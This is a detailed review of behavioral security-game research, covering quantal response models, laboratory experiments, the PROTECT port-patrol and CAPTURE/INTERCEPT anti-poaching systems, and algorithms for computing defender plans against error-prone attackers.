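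Weighted SUQR improved once players had faced a wider range of coverage. On the first map it beat maximin in rounds three, four and five, but needed all five rounds to make up its early loss. On the second map it never caught up. Robust SUQR beat maximin in the last two rounds on the first map, too late to make up its earlier losses. Bayesian SUQR did worst over the five rounds on both maps, although it had been the basis of a system for planning ranger patrols. It may have done badly because the version in this experiment estimated a separate set of weights from each attack, and a single choice provides very little information about three or four weights.

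SHARP did better than all its rivals from the second round on. In that round it beat maximin by only a small absolute margin, so its main benefit was avoiding the very poor results of the other models. On the first map, Kar and colleagues also tested SHARP without the discount. This version beat weighted SUQR but did worse than the full model, which suggests that both attractiveness and caution helped.

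In a real park, a bad second round could do serious harm. A round may last for months, and the animals killed in that time can't be brought back. Rangers who suffer heavy losses may also stop trusting the software before it has had time to learn.

### Which way does the weighting curve bend?

Kar and colleagues found that the fitted curve was S-shaped under every plan they examined, the reverse of the shape prospect theory predicts. The curve kept that shape from the first round to the fourth, so repeated play does not explain it. They cite other researchers who found S-shaped curves, including in experiments in Uganda, India and Ethiopia.

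*Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games* reports an S-shaped curve from a different game. The 167 players moved around a six-station metro system collecting stars while two officers patrolled. Each station held between 2 and 10 stars. A player who met an officer got nothing but was not penalized, and after each visit the game had a 10% chance of ending. Players knew the share of time the officers spent at each station, but not the officers' current locations. The best of the study's ten models added a weighting curve to SUQR, with γ = 1.6 as in the poaching example.

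The two curves have the same shape but weight the same probability differently. Players in the poaching game treated 25% coverage as if it were 17%. Players in the metro game, where δ was 3.2, treated it as 36% and underweighted only probabilities below about 0.13. They also cared more about gains than losses, the reverse of the usual loss aversion, though a "loss" in that game only meant moving to a station with fewer stars.

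The shape of the curve also depends on the model that includes it. When the same study added a weighting curve to a model based on expected reward, the fitted values were δ = 1.8 and γ = 0.6, which produce the inverse S of prospect theory. With these values, a 5% chance counts as 24% and a 95% chance as 91%. That model predicted choices less accurately, with an error of 0.178 against 0.164, and it used a forecast of the officers' positions instead of their average coverage. Even so, the same players appear to overweight small probabilities in one model and underweight them in another.

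The likely reason is that the curve represents different things in the two kinds of model. In prospect theory, it multiplies payoffs and describes how people weigh the chance of getting them. In SUQR and SHARP, it is a separate term in a sum and describes how much people dislike a given level of coverage. With the values from the poaching game, a rise in coverage from 40% to 60% deters players about twice as much as a rise from 5% to 25%. People who weigh payoffs exactly as prospect theory says could also respond this way, so the S-shaped curves do not refute the theory.

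Cui and John had the same difficulty with attitudes to risk. When they added a risk parameter to the expected-utility model, players in all three experiments looked risk-averse, but adding it to the weighted sum of coverage, reward and penalty made the same players look risk-seeking. A defender can use such parameters to predict choices, but they are poor evidence of how attackers think.

It is also uncertain how much the curve improves prediction. In the metro study, the best model clearly beat plain quantal response (p = 0.005), but its advantage over ordinary SUQR in the test data could easily have been chance (p = 0.34). Including the curve did improve a measure of fit that penalizes extra parameters.

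### Attackers who settle down

In most of these experiments, a player made only a few choices against any one plan. *Adversaries Wising Up*, by Abbasi, Ben-Asher and colleagues, extended the metro game to at least 50 attacks and analyzed 191 players. It grouped the players by *mobility*, the share of attacks for which a player moved to a different station. Low-mobility players moved at most 10% of the time, high-mobility players moved at least 70% of the time, and the rest fell in between.

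| Mobility | Average rank of the stations attacked (1 is best) | Fitted λ |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.2 | 1.28 |
| Medium | 1.7 | 0.69 |
| High | 3.0 | 0.07 |
| All players together | – | 0.41 |

An extra point of expected utility multiplied a station's odds of being chosen by 3.6 for the low-mobility group but by only 1.07 for the high-mobility group, who chose almost at random, so a single λ of 0.41 describes neither group. Part of the difference follows from the rules of the game. Travel takes time, and Abbasi and colleagues measured utility per unit of time, so staying put tends to score well by definition.

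Players also changed over the 50 attacks. Many moved into the low-mobility group, and the fitted λ rose. A defender who estimates λ from early attacks may therefore underestimate how accurate later attackers will be. Abbasi and colleagues refitted the models after every ten attacks. This cut SUQR's prediction error from 0.35 to 0.17 for low-mobility players, but only from 0.24 to 0.23 for the whole population. For high-mobility players, the error rose slightly.

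Cui and John found that attackers in the Guards and Treasures data also differed in their goals. Of the 653 players in their largest experiment, 282 were best fit by a sum that included both sides' payoffs, and another 168 by a model in which attackers balance avoiding capture, gaining as much as possible and hurting the defender. A spread of λ alone would not capture these differences, because λ describes only how carefully attackers choose.

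### Does better prediction give better defense?

Most comparisons of models assume that the model with the most accurate predictions also produces the best defense, but researchers seldom test this. Ford, Nguyen and colleagues tested it in *Beware the Soothsayer*. They first used existing data from a Guards and Treasures game with 24 targets to compare how well quantal response and SUQR predicted attacks and how well each had protected the defender. The same model did better on both in 85% or 91% of comparisons, depending on the measure of error.

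Ford and colleagues then ran a new experiment on *network security games*, in which a smuggler picks a route through a graph and the defender blocks some of its edges. Each of the 394 players traveled through 15 graphs, toward targets worth 3, 5 or 8 points. The researchers correlated each model's prediction error with the defender's actual results. Lower error went strongly with better results (a correlation below −0.7) in only 22% to 24% of cases.

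The percentages make the contrast look larger than it is. With two models to compare, tossing a coin would give 50%. With six models, unrelated numbers would reach a correlation of −0.7 less than one time in ten. The network result is somewhat better than chance, but far too weak for a defender to choose a model by its accuracy alone. An accurate model can still lead to a bad plan if its few errors fall on the routes where an attack does the most damage. The plan also changes the coverage attackers see, so the defender relies on predictions for conditions in which nobody has tested the model.

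More data of the same kind would probably not have solved the problem, because most models' errors had leveled off by 33 observations. The variety of the data mattered more than the amount. Models trained on responses to maximin plans, the natural choice for a defender who knows nothing about her attackers, were only about half as reliable as those trained on responses to plans built on a version of SUQR, although the two data sets were about the same size. Across the 15 graphs, the maximin plans had offered attackers 50 distinct combinations of coverage and reward, and the SUQR plans had offered 86.

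## Port patrols and poaching: the models outside the laboratory, 2011–2020

Outside the laboratory, attackers don't see a table of payoffs, and defenders learn of an attack only if they detect it. The first deployed system built on quantal response scheduled patrols for a port where there had been no attacks to learn from. Researchers later turned to poaching, where attacks were common enough to predict.

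### PROTECT: a model of attacks that did not come

In April 2011 the US Coast Guard began scheduling patrol boats in the port of Boston with PROTECT (Port Resilience Operational/Tactical Enforcement to Combat Terrorism). In *PROTECT in the Ports of Boston, New York and Beyond*, Shieh, An and colleagues (2012) group nearby targets into nine patrol areas. At each area on its route, a crew carries out a shorter or longer activity, and longer ones have a better chance of stopping an attack. Coverage therefore combines the chance that a boat is present with the chance that its activity works. An algorithm called PASAQ finds the mix of patrols that maximizes the Coast Guard's average utility against a logit attacker.

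Neither the payoffs nor λ came from observed attacks. A risk analysis firm valued the targets by likely casualties and economic damage, and the designers treated the game as zero-sum. Coast Guard experts ruled out both a random attacker and a perfectly rational one. With Boston's payoffs, an attacker with λ = 4 concentrates on a single target, so the designers considered values from 0.5 to 4. They chose 1.5 because it gave the best average result over that range.

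In a zero-sum game, the DOBSS plan is also the maximin plan, so PROTECT gives up some guaranteed protection for better results against attackers who make mistakes. In simulations, PROTECT beat DOBSS throughout the range from 0.5 to 4, and it also did better when boats sometimes strayed from the schedule. But every simulated attacker followed the logit formula, so these results show what the Coast Guard would gain if real attackers followed it too.

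The evidence from the port concerns the patrols. *A Deployed Quantal Response-Based Patrol Planning System for the U.S. Coast Guard* (An, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2013) compared schedules from before and after the Coast Guard adopted PROTECT. Previously, boats went out much less on one day of the week than on the others, and they did not consistently visit the more valuable areas more often. Both problems disappeared under PROTECT. A Coast Guard team playing the role of terrorists judged the new patrols a better deterrent. Without any extra boats, crews also began to report illicit activity in the port, where there had been no documented reports before.

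The mock attackers had also given the crews better guidance on how to patrol, so the improvements cannot all be credited to PROTECT. More importantly, any scheduler that randomizes and favors valuable targets might have brought the same improvements, including one that assumes a perfectly rational attacker. Quantal response and perfect rationality predict different distributions of attacks across targets, so a port with no attacks cannot show which model is more accurate. A year without attacks is consistent with both models, and also with nobody having planned one. Other ports adopted the system anyway. According to The Maritime Executive's *USC Engineered AntiTerrorism System Deployed at Ports of Los Angeles*, New York adopted it in early 2012, followed by Los Angeles and Long Beach.

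### CAPTURE: what poachers do and what rangers see

Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda covers about 2,500 square kilometers. Its rangers patrol on foot and record the snares, carcasses and other signs of poaching they find. Researchers were already using PAWS (Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security) to plan ranger patrols elsewhere. PAWS relied on SUQR, a model that assumes rangers detect every attack, know how many poachers there are, and can treat each season separately.

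Nguyen, Sinha and colleagues (2016), in *CAPTURE*, dropped all three assumptions. Their model has two layers. The first gives the chance that poachers attack a square kilometer of the park in a given period:

P(attack) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Here s is a weighted sum of the rangers' coverage, whether poachers attacked the cell in the previous period, and seven features such as animal density, slope and distance to roads. This resembles SUQR's weighted sum, but each cell now has its own probability, so the analyst need not know the number of attackers. The second layer gives the chance that rangers notice an attack:

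P(find | attack) = c × d

where c is the chance that they patrol the cell and d, which depends on the terrain, is the chance that they spot something when they do.

Suppose poachers attack a cell with probability 0.3, rangers patrol it half the time, and a patrol detects 40% of attacks. The rangers will record an attack only 6% of the time. If they record nothing, the chance that poachers attacked is still 26%, down from 30%. A model that treats every blank record as a safe cell will therefore badly underestimate poaching.

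Nobody observes the attacks directly, so CAPTURE estimates them along with the weights. It starts with a guess at the weights, uses it to estimate how likely an attack was in each cell, refits the weights to those estimates, and repeats until the weights converge.

Nguyen and colleagues tested CAPTURE on ranger records from 2003 to 2014, training on four years and predicting the fifth. They measured how often a model scored a randomly chosen cell with recorded poaching higher than a randomly chosen cell without it, so guessing would score 0.5. For poaching of large animals such as elephants and hippos, CAPTURE averaged 0.75 and SUQR 0.58. SUQR had worked well for online volunteers, but it predicted the behavior of real poachers only a little better than guessing. A version of CAPTURE without the effect of past attacks still scored 0.71, so other parts of the model accounted for most of its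 improvement over SUQR.

CAPTURE's estimates of how strongly patrols deter poachers were much less consistent. For one type of poaching in one season, the fitted weight on coverage was −0.7 in 2011, −1.78 in 2013 and −17.39 in 2014. If coverage rises by ten percentage points, the 2011 weight implies a 7% fall in the odds of an attack, and the 2014 weight implies an 82% fall. Nguyen and colleagues interpret this as evidence that patrols mattered more in 2014. Poachers may have changed, but the 25-fold difference looks more like a sign that the model cannot estimate the weight reliably.

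Nguyen and colleagues computed patrols that outperformed maximin plans, SUQR-based plans and the rangers' actual patrols, but only in simulations where the poachers behaved as CAPTURE predicts.

### INTERCEPT: five decision trees

CAPTURE had been better at predicting what rangers would find than where poachers would go. Kar, Ford and colleagues (2017) report in *Cloudy with a Chance of Poaching* that it sometimes gave 80% of the park's cells an attack probability near 100%. This error is possible because CAPTURE has one layer for attacks and another for whether rangers detect them. If rangers record poaching on 6% of visits to a kind of cell, the model fits the records equally well whether poachers attack 12% of the time and rangers detect half the attacks, or poachers always attack and rangers detect 6% of the attacks. Three modified versions of CAPTURE did not solve the problem, and the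 model took about six hours to run.

Kar and colleagues replaced it with INTERCEPT, an ensemble of five *decision trees* that predicts by majority vote. A decision tree sorts cells by yes-or-no questions, such as whether a cell is near water and then whether it has many animals, to predict "attacked" or "not attacked." One of the five is a standard tree. Two also use whether a cell borders several others that an earlier tree had flagged, which helps them detect clusters of poaching. The last two receive a smaller penalty for false alarms during training, because a cell with no recorded poaching may have well-hidden snares. Rangers and conservation experts can read the trees' rules and check whether they make sense much more easily than they can with a sum of a dozen weights.

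The trees learned from records that began in 2003, and Kar and colleagues tested them on 2014 and 2015. Ordinary accuracy is a poor measure when few cells have recorded attacks, since a model that never predicts one will usually be right. They used a score designed for data in which only the positive cases are certain:

(share of known attacked cells that the model flags)² / (share of all cells that it flags)

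A model that flags the whole park scores 1.

| Model | Score, 2014 | Score, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| CAPTURE | 3.52 | 1.08 |
| CAPTURE with the previous period's patrols | 1.29 | 0.87 |
| Support vector machine | 1.18 | 0.72 |
| Boosted decision trees (AdaBoost) | 1.22 | 0.86 |
| Single decision tree | 1.80 | 2.01 |
| INTERCEPT | 5.83 | 3.46 |

Kar and colleagues report that the 2015 result improved on CAPTURE by a factor of about 3.5, though the ratio of the two scores in the table is 3.2. The formula implies that INTERCEPT flagged about 5% of the park and identified 41% of the cells with recorded poaching, while CAPTURE flagged about 37% and identified 63%. INTERCEPT's map is far more useful for rangers who can visit only a small part of the park.

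The advantage was smaller in 2014, at a factor of 1.7, and 2015 was unusual because the way rangers collected data had changed. To turn CAPTURE's probabilities into yes-or-no predictions, Kar and colleagues set the cut-off at the average probability. A higher cut-off would have flagged fewer cells and might have scored better. They also removed about a tenth of the test data because those cells matched cells in the training data but had the opposite label. This may have favored decision trees, which can fit the training data closely.

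### Sending rangers to look

In the first field test, rangers spent a month patrolling two areas of about nine square kilometers each. INTERCEPT had predicted several attacks in both, and rangers had seldom gone there. They found a poached elephant, a roll of elephant snares, ten antelope snares not yet set, and one active snare. They recorded 25 findings in total, compared with a historical average of 2.28 a month in and around those areas.

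Nineteen of the 25 findings were signs of trespassing, such as litter and ashes. Without them, the comparison is 6 against a historical average of about 2.1. That average was also low partly because rangers had rarely looked. The trial had no control group, and *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (Xu, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) calls it inconclusive.

In *Taking it for a Test Drive*, Gholami, Ford and colleagues (2017) combined two models. A larger ensemble of decision trees covered the whole park. In the few districts with the richest records, they added a model in which an attack on one cell makes attacks on its neighbors more or less likely, with a separate layer for detection, as in CAPTURE. Most of the hybrid's score came from the trees, which scored 4.75 alone on the 2016 data, compared with 4.88 for the hybrid.

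In the same comparison, a much simpler rule scored 3.4 in 2016, well above INTERCEPT's 2.23. The rule flagged every cell where rangers had found poaching in the training years. Either poachers return to the same places or rangers keep finding them in the same places, and a model can be quite accurate without distinguishing between the two.

For five months, rangers visited 27 areas without knowing which ones the hybrid model had rated high-risk. They made 15 snare sightings in the five high-risk areas (0.12 per kilometer walked) and four in the 22 low-risk areas (0.01 per kilometer). The test was encouraging, but it rested on very few areas. All 15 high-risk sightings came from two areas, and three low-risk areas also had snares. If the five areas with snares had been scattered at random among the 27, at least two would have fallen in the high-risk group about 22% of the time.

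Xu and colleagues ran larger tests in Murchison Falls National Park, also in Uganda, and in Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. They again hid the ratings from the rangers. The table combines the results of two rounds in each park.

| Park and predicted risk | Patrolled cells with poaching | Kilometers patrolled | Cells with poaching per 100 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, high | 43% | 269 | 8.6 |
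| Murchison Falls, medium | 22% | 115 | 10.4 |
| Murchison Falls, low | 13% | 58 | 5.2 |
| Srepok, high | 33% | 175 | 12.0 |
| Srepok, medium | 11% | 181 | 3.9 |
| Srepok, low | 0% | 173 | 0 |

In Murchison Falls, rangers covered about twice as much ground per cell in the high-risk areas as in the others. Some of the difference in findings must come from that extra searching, and rangers found slightly more per kilometer in the medium-risk areas than in the high-risk ones. In Srepok, rangers put almost equal effort into the three groups and still found clearly more poaching in the areas rated higher-risk. The Srepok result is the best evidence that such models can find poaching where rangers have not been looking. During one month of that test, rangers removed more than 1,000 snares, compared with their usual 200 to 300.

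### Prediction and response to a new plan

INTERCEPT's success led Kar and colleagues to question whether complex behavioral models had a future in real applications. Quantal response and the models derived from it came from laboratory experiments with few targets, plentiful data and complete records of every choice. In the park, where the data were sparse and noisy, INTERCEPT predicted better with a simple model that had no theory of the attacker.

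The results support the narrower claim that one well-chosen ensemble beat the behavioral models, while several standard methods did not. CAPTURE outscored the support vector machine and boosted trees in both years, and a single decision tree in 2014. Logistic regression predicted no attacks.

Game theorists also make the more basic point that a forecast is about where poachers will go if patrols continue much as before, but a defender wants to know what will happen after she changes them. In the two-target game, suppose that the guard has been at each target half the time and that 73% of attacks have hit A. A forecast that 73% will keep hitting A is correct if the guard's schedule stays the same. But a defender who uses it to choose a new schedule will keep the guard at A all the time, expecting to lose about 2.4. If the attackers follow the logit formula with λ = 0.5, 88% of them will then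 go to B and she will lose 7.9.

Past correlations between patrols and poaching may not reveal how poachers respond to patrols. Rangers go where they expect snares, and they find more where they search more. Heavily patrolled cells can therefore have more recorded poaching even if every patrol discourages poachers. In laboratory games, researchers could change the coverage and observe how people responded. A behavioral model fitted to ranger records has to estimate the response from these same patrols, and CAPTURE's unstable weights show that such estimates can be very unreliable.

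Later versions of PAWS plan patrols with a learned response. Xu and colleagues' system estimates how the chance of finding poaching in each cell changes with patrol effort, then chooses routes that maximize total finds. This handles detection well, but the model assumes a separate poacher in each cell, who can give up but cannot move to a neighboring cell. Patrols are also scored by the snares they find, so a patrol scores lower if it scares poachers away before they set any.

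### Do patrols deter poachers or move them?

If poachers ignored patrols, a good forecast would be enough and the reply would have little practical force. Earlier studies had mostly failed to find clear evidence of a response. Xu, Perrault and colleagues (2020), in *Game Theory on the Ground*, looked for one in records from Queen Elizabeth and Murchison Falls between 2010 and 2016. They modeled the chance that rangers detect illegal activity in a cell with a logistic function of

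aᵢ + β × (current patrol effort) + γ × (past patrol effort)

where aᵢ is the cell's own attractiveness to poachers. Including current effort matters because rangers who walk less also find less, which could otherwise look like deterrence.

Xu, Perrault and colleagues found a negative γ at every time scale they tried. In Queen Elizabeth, an additional 1.4 kilometers of patrol in a cell over three months (one standard deviation) lowered the odds of detecting poaching there in the next three months by about 7%. Over a year, one standard deviation of extra effort lowered the next year's odds by about 26%. They give no margins of error, but the consistent sign supports the view that patrols deter poaching.

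These effects are small compared with the differences between cells. The standard deviation of aᵢ was more than 4, while γ was never stronger than −0.31. Knowing which cells poachers like therefore helps a ranger decide where to look next month far more than knowing how poachers will react. This helps explain how decision trees could do so well without modeling that reaction. The reaction matters more when managers move a large share of patrols to new areas and keep them there.

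Poachers also seem to react to losing snares rather than to the patrol plan itself. In Queen Elizabeth, only 111 of 89,491 patrol observations were direct encounters with poachers, so few poachers can know a cell's coverage as a Stackelberg attacker does, but they can notice a missing snare. When Xu, Perrault and colleagues replaced past patrol effort with past finds, the estimated deterrent effect was usually larger, up to a 40% fall in the odds from one year to the next. Part of this may be a statistical artifact. A cell's attractiveness is estimated from the same few years of finds, so a year with unusually many finds will tend to be followed by one with fewer, whatever poachers do.

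The evidence that poachers move to nearby cells is harder to judge. Xu, Perrault and colleagues found more poaching in cells whose neighbors had more past finds, and concluded that patrols had displaced it. But finds don't measure patrol effort, and poaching that spreads or clusters for other reasons would give the same result. A follow-up, *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security* (2021), reports that more patrolling in neighboring cells was associated with more poaching a month later, which is closer to a test of displacement.

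If poachers respond to patrols by moving to neighboring cells, each family of models gets part of that response wrong. INTERCEPT does not model any response to a new patrol plan. CAPTURE models deterrence within a cell but not movement to another cell. Quantal response models shift attacks elsewhere when coverage of a cell rises, but the logit formula increases attacks by the same percentage in every other cell, regardless of distance.

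### Missing snares and guessed payoffs

More records of the same kind would not settle these questions, because the records cover only places where rangers went. Xu, Perrault and colleagues cite an estimate that rangers remove about 10% of snares. In Srepok, where rangers travel by motorbike and can easily miss things, only 0.36% of the historical records contain poaching. The field tests also measured only the poaching that rangers found, and none measured whether poaching fell afterwards.

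The payoffs are even less certain. Applications of security games to wildlife usually infer what a cell is worth to a poacher from features such as animal density and terrain. In CAPTURE's planning test, the rangers' loss from an attack was the cell's animal density, and the poachers' gain was the same because the game was zero-sum. But a villager hunting for meat and an ivory trader want different animals, and neither necessarily values a cell as a conservationist would. An analyst who fits λ to guessed payoffs will treat any error in those guesses as a mistake by the poacher. The estimate of λ may then be too low even if each poacher chooses carefully, and a defender who relies on it could leave gaps in the patrols that careful poachers will find.

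## Computing, learning and insuring against a noisy attacker, 2012–2026

The poaching studies left defenders unsure what attackers want and how carefully they choose. A defender who knew both would still have to find her best plan, which is harder against an attacker who makes mistakes than against one who never does. From 2012, researchers looked for faster ways to compute such plans, ways to learn an attacker's payoffs from his choices, and plans that work well even when the estimates are wrong. This work consists almost entirely of proofs and simulations.

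### The quantal Stackelberg equilibrium

The *quantal Stackelberg equilibrium*, which BRQR searches for, is the plan that gives the defender the highest average utility against an attacker whose choices follow quantal response. In the two-target game with λ = 5, this plan covers A with probability 0.61. The equilibrium needs no tie-breaking rule, because the logit formula gives equally attractive targets equal probabilities.

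This problem is difficult because the defender's utility is not a *concave* function of her plan. The graph of a concave function is shaped like a dome, so a computer can find the top by always moving uphill. In the two-target game with λ = 5, the defender's utility rises slowly to −2.44 at x = 0.61, falls sharply to −5.76 by x = 0.70 as most attackers switch to B, and then falls gently to −9, whereas a dome never gets less steep on the way down.

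This game still has only one peak, but larger games can have many. Černý, Lisý and colleagues (2020), in *Dinkelbach-Type Algorithm for Computing Quantal Stackelberg Equilibrium*, constructed games in which the defender has two actions and the attacker has n. They conjectured that the defender's utility has at least n − 1 peaks, and confirmed this numerically for n up to 100. A search that only moves uphill can easily stop at a lower peak, which is why BRQR needed so many starting points.

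### PASAQ and the Dinkelbach method

Yang, Ordonez and Tambe (2012), in *Computing Optimal Strategy against Quantal Response in Security Games*, replaced the uphill search with a series of yes-or-no questions. They guess a utility r and ask whether any plan gives the defender at least that much. Her utility is a fraction, with the sum of all the attacker's exponential terms at the bottom. Multiplying by that sum removes the fraction, so the answer is yes if some plan satisfies

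Σᵢ e^(λUᵢᵃ)(Uᵢᵈ − r) ≥ 0

In the two-target game, the defender's utility must lie between −9 and 0. With λ = 5, a first test at the midpoint shows that the defender can achieve at least −4.5. The next two tests show that the defender can't achieve −2.25 but can achieve at least −3.375. Each test halves the range, so ten tests narrow it to less than 0.01.

Each term in the sum depends on the coverage of only one target, which makes the questions much easier to answer than the original problem. If guards can go anywhere, an algorithm called GOSAQ uses a change of variables to turn each question into a convex problem that standard software solves reliably. PASAQ, which the Coast Guard used, replaces each curve with short straight segments, so it can also handle guards restricted to particular routes. Its error shrinks toward zero as the segments get shorter and the guesses get closer together.

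On random games with up to 1,000 targets, PASAQ with more than ten segments per curve did almost as well as GOSAQ. BRQR took longer and found worse plans, even with 100 starting points. When the guards' assignments were restricted, PASAQ solved games with 200 targets and 12,000 possible assignments in under four minutes.

Černý and colleagues recognized these yes-or-no questions as an instance of Werner Dinkelbach's 1967 method for maximizing fractions, and extended the method to games that are not about guarding targets. In random games with up to 7,500 defender actions, their algorithm ran up to 25 times as fast as a single uphill search. When the attacker's errors followed the logit formula, the uphill search did not come within 1% of the algorithm's result in 20 attempts. Both results came from games in which the defender's payoff from each attacker action was a fixed multiple of the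 attacker's. Without that restriction, the algorithm's approximation was cruder, and its plans were often worse than the uphill search's, by up to 12% with logit errors.

In games with several moves, the attacker can make a separate mistake at each one. *Computing Quantal Stackelberg Equilibrium in Extensive-Form Games* (Černý, Lisý and colleagues, 2021) proves that finding the defender's best plan in such games is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case quickly. It also gives an example in which a plan made for a perfectly rational opponent is close to the worst possible choice.

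In that example, the follower can end the game at once, which gives the leader 18 and the follower 14. If he continues, the leader chooses between two moves. The first gives her 12 and him 16. The second lets him choose again, and he will almost certainly take an option in which she loses 8 and he gets 11. A perfectly rational follower ends the game at once if the leader plans to make the first of these moves no more than 60% of the time, so every such plan gives her 18. Against a logit follower with λ = 0.83, the 60% plan gives her only about 11, close to the lowest value of any plan, while never making the first move gives her about 16. If λ is 0.33, the leader does best by always making that move, which gives her about 14.

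### What mistakes reveal about payoffs

All these algorithms take the attacker's payoffs as given. *Inverse game theory* infers those payoffs from the attacker's choices. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*, showed that this can be much easier when the attacker makes mistakes, an effect they call "the blessing of bounded rationality."

The reason follows from the logit formula. Rearranging it gives

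Uᵢᵃ − Uⱼᵃ = ln(qᵢ/qⱼ) / λ

so the shares of attacks on two targets reveal how much more one is worth to the attacker than the other. Suppose the defender in the two-target game knows that λ is 0.5 but not what the attacker wants. When she covers A half the time, 73% of attacks hit A, so A must be worth 2 points more than B. When she covers A a quarter of the time, the share is 92%, and the difference is about 5 points. Expected utility changes in a straight line with coverage, so these two plans are enough to recover the whole difference, 8 − 12x, and predict the response to any other plan.

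A perfectly rational attacker would hit A every time under both plans. The defender would learn only that A is better, and would have to keep changing her coverage to find the point where he switches to B. With many targets there are many such switching points, and in the worst case the search takes exponentially long. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (2026) proves a similar result for a defender who faces several unknown types of attacker and sees only their best responses. In some games, any learning method's losses grow exponentially with the number of bits needed to write down the attackers' payoffs.

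Mistakes also provide information about options that a perfectly rational opponent would never choose. Wu and colleagues describe a game in which one of the follower's two options always pays him 0.9 and the other 1. If he takes the worse option, the leader gains 100 or loses 99, depending on her move. A leader who assumes perfect rationality ignores the worse option and chooses the move that risks losing 99, because it pays her 0.2 more when the follower takes the better option. But a logit follower with λ = 8 takes the worse option 31% of the time, so she loses about 30 on average, whereas her other move would gain her about 32.

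Wu and colleagues proved that if the leader can observe the exact shares, she needs only as many different plans as she has actions, however many options the follower has. They cite an earlier proof by Haghtalab and colleagues that three plans are enough in security games. If she sees only individual choices, the number of observations she needs also depends on how rare the rarest choice is. With λ = 5 and even coverage in the two-target game, only one attack in 22,000 hits B, so measuring B's share would take a very long time. With x = 0.65, B's share rises to 27%. One of Wu and colleagues' algorithms similarly changes the plan whenever nearly all the responses are the same. Very noisy attackers are also hard to learn from, because their choices barely depend on the payoffs.

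The method therefore works best with attackers who make a moderate number of mistakes, but it needs a great deal of data. Some of Wu and colleagues' simulations used 10 million responses per game, while rangers may find a few dozen snares in a season. The method also assumes that the analyst knows λ. Otherwise, the analyst can recover only λ times each difference in utility. That is enough to predict behavior, but not to distinguish a careless attacker with a lot at stake from a careful one with little at stake. And if the errors have a pattern, the analyst will mistake it for a preference. For example, the players in Guards and Treasures who were drawn to lightly guarded gates would appear to value the treasure behind those gates more than they did.

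### Other assumptions about errors

A defender can also learn directly how well her own plans work, without modeling the attacker. Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2021), in *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games*, trained a neural network to predict the defender's payoff from her coverage probabilities. A second program generated plans, combined and altered them at random, and kept those with high predicted payoffs.

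Żychowski and Mańdziuk tested their network on 90 simulated games with 4 to 128 targets, against attackers who followed anchoring, quantal response or prospect theory. In the largest one-step games with prospect-theory attackers, the defender averaged −0.462 with a plan that assumed perfect rationality and −0.347 with the network. A plan based on the attackers' exact decision rule was hardly better, at −0.345. But for each game the network was trained on 5,000 random plans labeled with their exact payoffs, and no real defender has such records. The quantal response attackers were also unusually careless. Their λ of 0.8 was close to the estimates from Guards and Treasures, but payoffs ran from −1 to 1 instead of −10 to 10, so it was equivalent to a λ of only 0.08 on the older scale.

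*A Quantal Response Analysis of Defender-Attacker Sequential Security Games* (Azim and Abdallah, 2024) models a defender who makes mistakes. She divides a budget between two sites and is more likely to choose better divisions, but doesn't always choose the best one. A perfectly rational attacker then hits the site where the expected loss is higher. Azim and Abdallah define the *Price of Quantal Anarchy* as the erring defender's expected loss divided by the smallest loss she could have achieved. In one of their examples, she chooses among five divisions, two of which leave a site with nothing. If she chose at random, her expected loss would be about 60 times the minimum. They leave the case of an erring attacker to future work.

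### The cost of counting on ties

The defender's errors matter less when a computer makes the plan, but the computer still needs a model of the attacker. Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, treat quantal response as insurance against getting that model wrong. Their defender plans for a logit attacker even though her λ may be wrong or the attacker may not follow the logit formula at all.

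They first proved that, as λ goes to infinity, the defender's utility in the quantal Stackelberg equilibrium approaches her utility in the strong Stackelberg equilibrium. The proof requires that she can get as close as she likes to her strong Stackelberg utility with plans that leave the attacker a single best target. In the two-target game, plans with x just below 2/3 do this, which is why her best utility approaches −2 as λ grows.

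This does not mean that the strong Stackelberg plan itself works well against a nearly perfect attacker. If several targets are exactly tied, a logit attacker divides his attacks among them evenly, whatever λ is. As λ grows, attacks on all other targets disappear, and the defender's utility approaches her average over the tied targets. The plan had promised her the best of them. Rahman and colleagues' measure of the shortfall is therefore

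(best defender utility among the tied targets) − (average defender utility among them)

In the two-target game, the perfect-rationality plan of x = 2/3 has a predicted payoff of −2 but yields −4 against every logit attacker, a shortfall of 2 points.

The usual remedy is to break the tie by lowering x slightly. With a logit attacker, how far x must fall depends on λ, because the attacker responds strongly to a difference in utility only if it is large compared with 1/λ. If λ is 5, lowering x from 2/3 to 0.65 raises the defender's utility from −4 to −3.11, and she must lower x to 0.61 to reach −2.44.

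### Simulated networks with real software flaws

Rahman and colleagues tested this on computer networks where the defender sets one decoy, or *honeypot*, to trap an intruder. She places it at random, using probabilities she has chosen. The attacker knows these probabilities and picks one machine. They based the payoffs on the severity scores that security teams use to rank real software flaws, including Log4Shell and Heartbleed. One network had eight machines, each with a different flaw. The other had 16, including three copies of the Log4Shell server and two gateways with a flaw called Ripple20. Each network had two sets of payoffs, one from version 2 of the scoring system and one from version 3.

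The table compares the two plans in the 16-machine games and the two-target game. The quantal plan assumes an attacker with λ = 2, and the table gives its utility against that attacker.

| Game | Tied targets | Perfect-rationality plan, promised | Perfect-rationality plan, against logit attackers | Quantal plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two targets | 2 | −2 | −4 | −2.81 |
| 16 machines, version 3 scores | 5 | −76.92 | about −77.4 | −77.28 |
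| 16 machines, version 2 scores | 9 | −63.09 | about −80 | −65.51 |

With version 3 scores, the five tied machines are the three Log4Shell servers and the two Ripple20 gateways. The defender's utility is −76.92, the predicted value, if the attacker chooses a server and −78.2 if he chooses a gateway. The average over the five machines is about −77.4, which explains the whole half-point shortfall. The two plans put the decoy on the same five machines with nearly the same probabilities. With version 2 scores, the defender's utilities at the nine tied machines range from −63.1 to −91.7, and the perfect-rationality plan falls about 17 points short of its predicted value. The quantal plan's lead in that game is a little smaller, about 14.5 points.

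Rahman and colleagues tested what happens when the defender misjudges λ by computing plans for six values from 0.5 to 50 and running each against attackers with each of the same six values. The quantal plan did better in all 144 comparisons, 36 per game. With version 3 scores and 16 machines, its lead ranged from 0.03 to 0.49 points and averaged 0.19. The comparisons have limited variety because they come from only four games, all built on the same eight flaws.

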